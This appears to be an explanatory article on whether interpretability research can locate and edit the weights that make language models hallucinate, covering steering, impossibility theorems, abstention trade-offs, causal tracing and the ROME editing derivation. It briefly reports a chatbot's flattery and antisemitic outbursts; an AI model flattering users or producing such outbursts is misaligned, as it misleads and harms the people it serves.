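# Can interpretability research find and edit the weights that make language models hallucinate?

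## What does it mean to say that certain weights cause a hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It computes each prediction from the preceding text using a very large set of numbers called weights, also known as parameters. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Language models sometimes produce falsehoods as fluently as truths. For example, a legal brief written by a model may cite a court case that never took place. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Apart from the prompt and some randomness in the choice of words, the weights determine everything a model writes, so it is natural to suspect that particular weights cause a particular falsehood, and to hope that someone could find and correct them.

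### From a question to an answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, "What is the national animal of Greenland?" The model correctly answered "Polar bear" when the prompt began with a few solved questions as examples. It answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt instead contained one solved question and a request for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

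In both cases the model begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in this model, and each block has two parts. The first is attention. It moves information between positions in the text: at each token, a set of attention heads computes how much to draw from every earlier token and copies information across accordingly. The second part, the MLP layer, processes each position separately. Its hidden units are neurons, 14,336 per block in Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its own incoming weights, sums the result and passes the sum through a simple function. The neuron's outgoing weights, scaled by that result, then go into the layer's output. In its plainest form the whole layer computes

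output = W_out · f(W_in · x)

where x is the incoming vector and the two matrices W_in and W_out hold weights. (Llama's version has a third matrix, which makes no difference here.) The numbers that the model computes along the way, including x, f(W_in · x) and the output, are activations. If the question were about Scotland, the activations from that word onwards would all be different, and every weight would be the same.

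After the last block, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. For the Greenland question, the main candidates are the token that begins "Polar bear" and the one that begins "Arctic fox". The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

A model recalls a fact partway through its computation. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced this recall by intervening on the attention links between chosen positions, and described three steps. First, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject ("Greenland") to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("national animal") then moves to the final position. Finally, the model extracts the attribute that fits the relation at that position,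 usually through attention heads. Many of those heads store subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so even in this simple account, facts are not stored in only one kind of layer.

A dense model such as Llama-3.1-8B uses all of its eight billion weights for every token, except the entries in the opening lookup table for words that aren't in the text. Many of the largest models use a smaller share. These "mixture of experts" models have many alternative MLP layers side by side and send each token through only a few of them. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes one with 675 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is only about 5% of the total, but it is still a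 very large number of weights, and the next token may go through different MLP layers.

### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination here means a fluent statement that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as true. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest also counted expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. The definition matters for repairing a model, because a change to the weights may make the model abstain, or answer "I don't know", where it used to invent something. Under the definition used here, that change removes a hallucination even though the model is no better informed.

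Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues sort hallucinations into four kinds, according to whether the model holds the right information and how certain it is of the wrong answer.

| | Model holds the right answer | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
| Low certainty | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

To place questions in the columns, they sampled six answers to each question from each of three models with seven to nine billion weights. They classed a model as holding the fact if all six of its answers were right, and as lacking it if all six were wrong. All six were wrong for about 30% of questions on TriviaQA, which includes the Greenland question, and about 62% on Natural Questions, a harder set. Few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

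The researchers then took the questions that a model had answered correctly every time and asked them again under other prompts. Some prompts asked for truthfulness, some imitated ordinary requests for help, and one told a story, with deliberate typing errors, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. The models now answered 3% to 14% of these questions wrongly, depending on the model and prompt. Under the realistic prompts, they gave between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers with high certainty. The researchers measured certainty in several ways, the simplest being the probability of the answer's first token. The answer "Arctic fox" belongs in the left-hand column. The same eight billion weights also produced the answer "polar bear", so the word "cause" needs care.

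Models also tend to fail on different questions. Among questions that two models could both answer, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. A list of one model's faults is therefore of little use for another.

But six wrong answers are weak evidence that a fact is missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a more generous test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question after the passage. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could write out intermediate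 reasoning first, they still could not recall 11–12%.

Small models encode fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. In a large model, the main problem with obscure facts seems to be recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. Developers are likely to train heavily on Wikipedia, so models would presumably lack far more facts from a company's internal records or last week's news. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a wrong answer means the model did not encode the fact.

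### Why the kind matters for a repair

If the model lacks the fact, rearranging what it already holds won't produce it, except by luck or inference, so the repair has to add the fact or get the model to abstain. If the fact is present, the repair has to improve retrieval. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction a year before *HACK*, in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, by sampling five answers per question. When no answer was correct, they concluded that the model needed outside knowledge or further training. When one to three were correct, they thought abstention was more promising. When four or five were correct, they judged that an intervention inside the model could bring the answer out.

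The later study tested this reasoning. The team averaged the activations of 48 attention heads over hallucinated answers, did the same for correct answers, and took the difference. They added this difference to the model's activations as it ran, to push it towards the state that goes with correct answers. The added vector contains no information about Greenland or any other subject, so it should help only where the right answer is already in the weights. It corrected about 13–21% of the errors on facts the models held, against 5–7% on facts they appeared to lack. All three models showed this gap, which supports sorting the errors this way. The effect was modest, though, as roughly four in five errors remained even on facts the models held.

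Kim and colleagues used a different method to divide errors in a similar way. They reworded each question up to 30 times without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. They call an error a semantic illusion if it disappears under at least one variation, and a confabulation if it persists under all of them. Seven existing methods that rely on uncertainty signals corrected about 30% of the illusions they flagged but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Those methods used only the original wording, so the difference in correction rates does not simply follow from the definitions.

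In the same experiment, 36% of the questions that two models got wrong were confabulations when the instructions asked only for an answer. When one of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, the figure fell to 4%, and nearly all the difference was counted as expressed uncertainty. Part of the drop comes from generous labelling, since a single "I don't know" among all the variations was enough to change a question's category. But for many facts these models could not produce, they could express uncertainty instead of confidently inventing an answer, without any change to their weights.

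### The claim in three parts

A common view is that some setting of the weights would stop a model hallucinating, but nobody can find that setting or put it in place. This view combines three claims. The first is that such a setting is possible, and theorems on whether hallucination is inevitable are relevant to it. The second is that nobody can work out which weights to change, and to what. The third is that nobody can make the change without ruining something else. Whether each claim is true may also depend on how much we want to fix. Getting Llama-3.1-8B to answer one wording of the Greenland question correctly is a small task. Getting it to use the fact properly wherever it matters is a larger one, and stopping it from inventing things in general is larger still.

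Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position close to the pessimistic half of this view in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes problems in the model underneath Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that the company "can't straightforwardly fix because nobody knows how it works". Those problems were antisemitic outbursts and flattery, not hallucinations. Yudkowsky and Soares are more reserved about hallucinations, writing in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* that it is unclear how hard the problem will be to remove; one clever trick might do it, or it might take a new kind of architecture. They attribute hallucinations to training on text prediction, which favours an invented citation over an admission of ignorance because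 the invention looks more like what a real lawyer would write.

*Why does gradient descent matter?* gives the general argument behind the authors' pessimism. Engineers have a good understanding of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but they barely understand the resulting numbers, and this limits how far they can shape a model's behaviour. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* adds that reading a model's internal state "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking". Both points bear on finding a hallucination-free setting of the weights and applying it, but neither establishes that such a setting exists, and the authors do not make the three-part claim as a whole.

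Their argument also leaves a gap, because a local repair could succeed even if nobody understands how the whole model works. A mechanic can replace a faulty part without being able to design the engine. Only experiments can settle whether language models have parts that can be repaired separately in this way.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

The claim that certain weights are responsible for a wrong answer may mean only that those weights took part in computing it. That is true of nearly all the weights in a dense model, so in this sense the claim doesn't distinguish them from the rest. The claim may instead mean that changing those weights would change the answer, or that they produce the answer with no contribution from the rest of the model.

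The second and third meanings are easy to confuse, but an example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose three parts of the model each add 3 points to the score for "Arctic", and "Polar" has 8 points. "Arctic" wins 9 to 8. Removing any one of the three parts would make "Polar" win, so each is responsible in the second sense, but none is responsible in the third because 3 points alone would lose to 8. Adding 2 points to "Polar" through a fourth part that had nothing to do with the fox would also correct the answer, but it wouldn't show where the error came from.

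Real models do seem to add up contributions in roughly this way. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found attention heads that respond to the relation in a question and are largely unaffected by the subject. For a question about a country's national animal, these heads would raise the scores of animals generally, whichever country it was, and other parts of the model would have to single out the right one. The paper counts a head as one of these if its average contribution to the output through the relation's words is more than ten times its contribution through the subject's. These heads help explain why wrong answers of the right type so often rank near the top. Preliminary results suggested that the subject had more effect on these heads in larger models.

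So an experiment that corrects an answer by changing some weights shows only that those weights are responsible in the second sense. A correlation shows less than that. Gao and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the activity of a small set of neurons, which they call "H-Neurons", predicts hallucination, but this correlation alone doesn't show that the neurons are responsible even in the second sense.

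### Editing and steering

Changing weights is also different from changing activations. Model editing overwrites some of the weights, and the new values affect every text the model processes. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations while the model runs, typically by replacing an activation vector v with v + αd, where d is the added vector and α is its strength. The original behaviour returns when the operator stops adding the vector. Llama's errors were corrected through 48 attention heads by steering.

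Yudkowsky describes a case in the same supplement. Chatbots at the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which activations were strong when a small Llama model gave this answer. Some of the strongest were related to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. This removed an influence on the error, but the researchers had not identified a weight to change, and the model's weights stayed the same.

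The two methods overlap, because adding the same vector at the same place for every text has the same effect as writing a constant permanently into the model at that point. It also carries the same risk of side effects. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that steering the main stream of activations between blocks damaged the model's general language ability. The damage was smaller when they intervened only where a detector had flagged a likely hallucination. A permanent edit applies to every text unless the new weights are themselves active only on the right inputs.

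Editing requires access to the weights, which the makers of many leading models keep private. When the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can change any of them. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, for example, announced the public release of the company's trillion-weight model. The hard part is knowing which weights to change and what else depends on them.

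## Is there a setting of the weights that never hallucinates?

There is a trivial setting that never hallucinates, in which the model replies "I don't know" to every prompt. Anyone with access to a model's weights could produce it by training the model on that one reply, but the model would be useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly more useful system that never hallucinates either, which combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can answer calculations such as "3 + 8" and questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

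Whether an error-free setting exists therefore depends on how much coverage we require, where coverage is the share of questions that the model answers rather than declines. At zero coverage, such a setting exists. Several theorems all rest on assumptions that a real model need not meet, though people often take them as proof that no error-free setting exists at any useful coverage.

### Facts that appear only once

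Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Good prediction tends to make a base model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied calibration to whole pieces of information rather than single tokens.

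They were interested in arbitrary facts, which don't follow from any rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that each training document contains at most one such fact, that all the documents are true, and that the model writes without a prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million documents each report one lunch, and that 200,000 of these lunches appear in only one document. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of the sample that has appeared exactly once, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of further documents will report a lunch that isn't among the million. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to unseen lunches. But it can't tell which of them took place, and there are far more imaginable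 lunches than real ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99% over training sets of n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (number of facts) / (number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The third term is tiny when false statements far outnumber true ones, and the last term is 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. The bound also requires that no unseen statement be much more likely than the others.

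The result doesn't explain many familiar hallucinations. According to Kalai and Vempala, the title of an article usually appears many times, on web pages, CVs and indexes, so their argument gives no reason for a model to invent references. It also gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. They warn against reading the result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, because training after pretraining can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated.

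### Generating statements and judging them

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended this work to models that receive prompts and may abstain. They did this by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognising them.

Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort this pile without further training if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the pile that this method sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of the model's own output that is wrong. Then

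err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the source of the training text gives them.

The proof has two cases. If the method accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds more than 1/|E| to err. It adds only half of 1/|E| to err_iiv because errors make up half the pile, which is where the factor of two comes from. In the second case, the method rejects true statements. If those statements make up 20% of the training source, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to everything below the threshold. The true statements there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less,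 and errors get the rest of that 20%.

Birthdays show what this means in practice. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that any training procedure satisfies, again with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if that number varies between questions. If 20% of the examples are singletons and N is a billion, the middle terms subtract about one percentage point, and a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 19% wrong. With a million examples, these terms subtract about 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small datasets.

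But this is a limit on training and doesn't show that error-free weights are impossible. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the source of its training text would be perfectly calibrated and would never state a falsehood, because the theorem assumes the source contains none. Kalai and colleagues mention this ideal model and note that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Weights that give everyone's birthday correctly could exist in a large enough model, but training can't single them out if the birthdays aren't in the data.

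Another part of the same paper concerns what weights can express. Let opt be the lowest sorting error that any setting of a given model's weights can achieve. Replacing err_iiv with opt in the first inequality gives a lower bound that holds for every setting. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, choose each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of". It must assign the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" after either prompt, so it errs at least half the time whatever its weights are.

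Modern models process the whole sentence, but they can still have trouble with the form of their input. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Taking several steps may therefore let a model answer questions that it has trouble answering in one.

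Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A model that makes no errors can still satisfy the inequality if its miscalibration, δ, is large enough. A model that always says "I don't know" does this, because it gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in ordinary text. Miscalibration in this sense can mean abstaining more often than the writers of the training text did, rather than being overconfident.

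The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In this version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) keep the inequality and state that models trained to behave well should be poorly calibrated. The lower bound depends on good calibration, which a developer who wants fewer hallucinations has no reason to preserve.

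### The computability argument

A different argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that turns one string of text into another, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. They construct a set of correct answers such that every model on a list gets at least one of them wrong.

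We can list the models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and the possible prompts as s0, s1, s2 and so on. If we define the correct answer to s0 as something other than h0's output, the correct answer to s1 as something other than h1's output, and so on, every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each prompt instead differs from the outputs of all the models at the same position or earlier in their list, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model h5, for example, is wrong on s5 and every later prompt. More training doesn't help, because the list includes each model at every stage of its training.

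The proof defines the truth in terms of the models' outputs. It shows that for any list of models, there is a possible set of facts about which every model gets something wrong. It doesn't show that the facts people ask about are such a set. Countries' national animals, for example, weren't chosen to contradict Llama. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) therefore goes too far in taking the proof as confirmation that current and future models will always hallucinate to some extent.

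The definition of hallucination is also unusually broad. Any output other than the single correct one counts, which taken literally would include "I don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and say that their theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. Their more concrete examples are tasks that need more computing time than a model has. One is to list all 2ⁿ strings of length n that can be written with two letters, which is over a million strings when n is 20. Such limits are real, but a model can decline the task instead of giving a wrong answer.

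The argument doesn't apply to a finite list of questions, since a program can store the answers. For infinite lists, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many errors may still be very rare. Suppose someone picks a whole number, with a 1/2 chance of picking 1, a 1/4 chance of 2, a 1/8 chance of 3, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the total chance of picking one of them is about one in a million.

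Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough error-free training data, one training procedure can push the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. The procedure memorises every question and answer in the data and returns an empty reply to any other question. This works because very long questions are rare, and a large enough data set will contain nearly all the short ones. But for questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, which is far out of reach. They offer memorisation only as a tool for the proof. The proof shows that the computability argument can't explain why hallucinations are common in practice. It doesn't show that any particular model has a nearly error-free setting of its weights, because the memorised table grows with the data while a model has a fixed number of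 weights.

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (April 2026), Imamura asked how much of the argument still holds when a system may abstain. In this setting, a program must reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every question in finite time and must never give a wrong "yes" or "no". Each question is whether a statement is provable in a formal theory of arithmetic. Some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. A program that searched through all possible proofs until it found a proof or a refutation would be right about every statement the theory proves or refutes, but it would run forever on the rest.

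Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A program can therefore avoid hallucinating, but only by abstaining on some questions that have a definite answer.

This limit applies only where no algorithm can settle all the questions. Imamura exempts arithmetic with addition alone, for which such an algorithm exists. Xu and colleagues list the same arithmetic among the problems on which models are bound to fail, because the time needed to settle a statement grows so quickly with its length. The two positions are compatible, because an algorithm can exist and still be too slow to use. Neither prevents a model from answering a finite set of questions about birthdays or national animals. Imamura adds that the theorem doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

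### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle inside the model, in the way it combines information. The paper pictures a model as an auction in which parts such as attention heads each hold some knowledge and bid to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

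- The parts report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer carries no more information or confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz uses a theorem from economics about the design of auctions and similar mechanisms to show that these properties cannot all hold when the parts compete over a shared fact.

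The result depends heavily on treating the model's parts like bidders in an auction, who have their own interests and may gain by misreporting what they know. Attention heads don't choose what to report, and training adjusts them all together. Karpowicz describes this setting as idealised and proves two further theorems with different assumptions. One is about parts that give conflicting probabilities for the next token. The other is about the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which adds the scores from different parts and then turns them into probabilities. Under the paper's accounting rule, the total is always more confident than the parts.

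That excess is a weak sign of hallucination. It appears for every input, so it would be there whether Llama answers "Polar bear" or "Arctic fox". Its size also depends on how we divide the model into parts, even though the division doesn't change the output. Karpowicz says that the theorem proves excess confidence but doesn't prove that the answer is false.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about the outcome. It could answer that the negotiations took place and that it has no information about how they ended. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it may seem "irritating and unsatisfying" next to a confident invention. The reply contains no hallucination, and a developer might well accept that drawback.

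### What abstention costs

If a model avoids hallucinating by abstaining, we need to know how many correct answers it loses. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It has learned the answers to 700 and guesses the other 300, getting 30 of the guesses right. It gives 730 correct answers and 270 false ones.

Now suppose a rule makes the model abstain on 80% of the questions where it would have guessed and, by mistake, on 5% of those it knows the answer to. It still guesses on 60 questions. If the rule blocks right and wrong guesses at the same rate, 6 of these guesses are right and 54 are wrong. The model also answers 665 of the questions it knows. In total, it gives 671 correct answers and 54 false ones, and abstains 275 times. That is 80% fewer false answers than without the rule, and 59 fewer correct ones.

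A stricter rule might withhold 99% of the guesses and 40% of the known answers. That would leave about 3 false answers but only 420 correct ones. A perfect rule would withhold all the guesses and nothing else, leaving 700 correct answers and no false ones. The theorems above don't exclude a perfect rule for these 1,000 questions, but the model would have to distinguish every known answer from every guess.

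In an experiment reported in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models released in 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They then added a consistency check, in which each model answered a question twice and, in a third run, judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the model abstained. The published scores imply roughly the following results, as percentages of all questions.

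| Model | Correct, without check | False, without check | Correct, with check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check lowered GPT-5's correct answers by about 7 points and its false answers by 30. It used each model's existing weights, so those weights already held some information about which answers were unreliable. No model came close to zero false answers, though, because a model can give the same false answer twice. Comparing two answers also takes three runs, and a single setting of the weights that did as well in one run would be a further achievement.

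Developers often have little incentive to look for such a setting. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at best. Under this kind of scoring, the invented model drops from 730 points to 671 when it adopts the first abstention rule. If tests deducted a point for each false answer, the same rule would raise its score from 460 to 617.

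Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model the penalty for a false answer in advance. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. The invented model's guesses are right 10% of the time, so guessing is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than a ninth of a point.

### One prompt and all prompts

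For a single prompt, a better setting of the weights is easy to show. If Llama answers "Arctic fox", and then answers "Polar bear" to the same wording after someone changes its weights, the new weights are a better setting for that prompt. There will usually be many such settings, because one answer barely constrains eight billion numbers. A longer list of prompts constrains the weights more, but a large enough model could memorise the answers to even a long list.

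A setting that works for all prompts must also handle questions that nobody has asked yet and questions that nobody can answer. The model must answer each prompt correctly or abstain, without abstaining so often that people stop using it. Apart from the limits imposed by a model's size, no theorem discussed here shows that this is impossible for ordinary factual questions. But nobody has produced such a setting, and a weight edit that corrects the answer to one prompt is not evidence that such a setting exists.

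## How is one answer traced to weights and changed?

Changing Llama's answer from "Arctic fox" to "Polar bear" requires choosing which of its eight billion weights to edit. The most widely used editing methods, which researchers call locate-then-edit, pick a place in the model using experiments on its activations, then compute a change to the weights there.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way of locating facts, called causal tracing, and a way of rewriting them, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights in 48 blocks. That model is very small by current standards, but newer methods still follow the same two steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, summarise these as finding the token and layer that do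 most to determine the answer, then changing the weights so that the layer produces a different vector at that token.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researchers record the vector at every token after every block, along with the probability of "Seattle".

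In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first block. The noise has three times the normal spread of these vectors, so the model now has little information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

The third run, corrupted with restoration, starts with the same noise. At one chosen token and block, the researchers replace the noisy vector with the one they recorded in the clean run, and the rest of the computation continues from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the vector's indirect effect:

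indirect effect = P(answer, corrupted with restoration) − P(answer, corrupted)

The researchers repeat this for every token and every block. A ten-token prompt has 480 vectors to test in GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues used ten noise samples per prompt, so a full trace takes nearly 5,000 runs.

They traced 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector could reverse much of this drop in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last few blocks, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle blocks. Restoring the vector there after block 15 (counting from zero) recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost.

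In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is in downtown" come after the subject. The model computes each token's vector only from that token and earlier ones, so the vector at the end of "Needle" is the same whatever words follow. This fits the earlier account of recall, in which early MLP layers add many attributes of a subject before attention extracts the relevant one.

Meng and colleagues then tested MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention layers recovered up to 1.6.

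They also restored single vectors while holding all the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from an early block no longer helped, while restoring one from a later block worked about as well as before. The natural explanation is that the early vector identifies the subject, the middle MLP layers use it to look up facts, and the vector already contains those facts by the later blocks. Traces of two larger models, GPT-J with six billion weights and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, looked similar.

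These are averages, and some prompts don't fit them. When the model named the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was part of "Mitsubishi".

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, adapted the three runs to a model that takes speech as input. A recording has no tokens marking where a name begins and ends, so they used software to find when the speaker says the subject and added noise only to that stretch. The largest effects came from the later layers of the part that processes sound, with a second peak in the language model that follows it. Facts in such a model therefore don't seem to depend on a single group of layers.

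Causal tracing directly identifies important activations, but concluding that the weights of nearby MLP layers store the fact takes a further inference. Researchers also disagree about whether tracing picks the best layer to edit. They rarely trace each error before editing, and often choose the layer once per model instead. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that ROME edits a layer fixed in advance for each model. For GPT-J, the default is layer 6, chosen from averaged traces. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used a software library's default layer and did no tracing.

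### The MLP layer as a lookup table

An MLP layer computes W_out · f(W_in · x). ROME leaves W_in unchanged and treats W_out, called W from here on, as a lookup table. The vector f(W_in · x), which has one number per neuron, is the key k, and the layer's output is the value v = Wk. To change what the layer adds for one subject, ROME computes a key k* that represents the subject, a value v* that leads the model to output the edit target, and a new matrix that maps k* to v*.

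The key comes from running the model on the subject. For the Greenland question, the editor would put "Greenland" after several short, random pieces of text, record the key at the name's last token each time, and average the results. The random text makes the edit depend less on what precedes the name. Without it, ROME's overall score in one test fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The key contains nothing about national animals, so a question about Greenland's capital would produce a similar key.

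The value has to supply the new fact. ROME finds it by gradient descent, which at this stage adjusts only the numbers in a single vector, not the model's weights. In each round, the editor substitutes a trial vector for the MLP layer's output at the last token of "Greenland", measures the probability of "Polar bear", and calculates how to change each number in the vector to raise that probability. The result after at most 20 rounds is v*.

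Many vectors would produce "Polar bear", but some would also damage the model's other predictions about Greenland. ROME therefore minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, averaged over the random prefixes. The second measures how far the model's predictions for "Greenland is a" have moved from the original ones, which discourages vectors that make the model describe Greenland as, for example, a kind of bear.

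### Deriving the new matrix

Many matrices turn k* into v*. ROME looks for one that changes as little as possible for other keys.

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that the layer already handles, and let the columns of V be their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². A standard result then gives

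W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error while satisfying Ŵk* = v* exactly. The method of Lagrange multipliers, which handles minimisation under a constraint, adds one term:

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector still to be found. Write C for K Kᵀ, which summarises how strongly and in what combinations ordinary text activates the neurons. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives

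Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Finally, putting this into Ŵk* = v* and solving for Λ gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the desired value and the one the layer gives now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to close the gap exactly.

Training doesn't really fit W to a list of keys and values in this way, but the same formula follows without that assumption if the aim is to change the layer's current outputs as little as possible.

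Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia articles. Doubling every entry of C leaves Ŵ the same, so only the entries' relative sizes matter.

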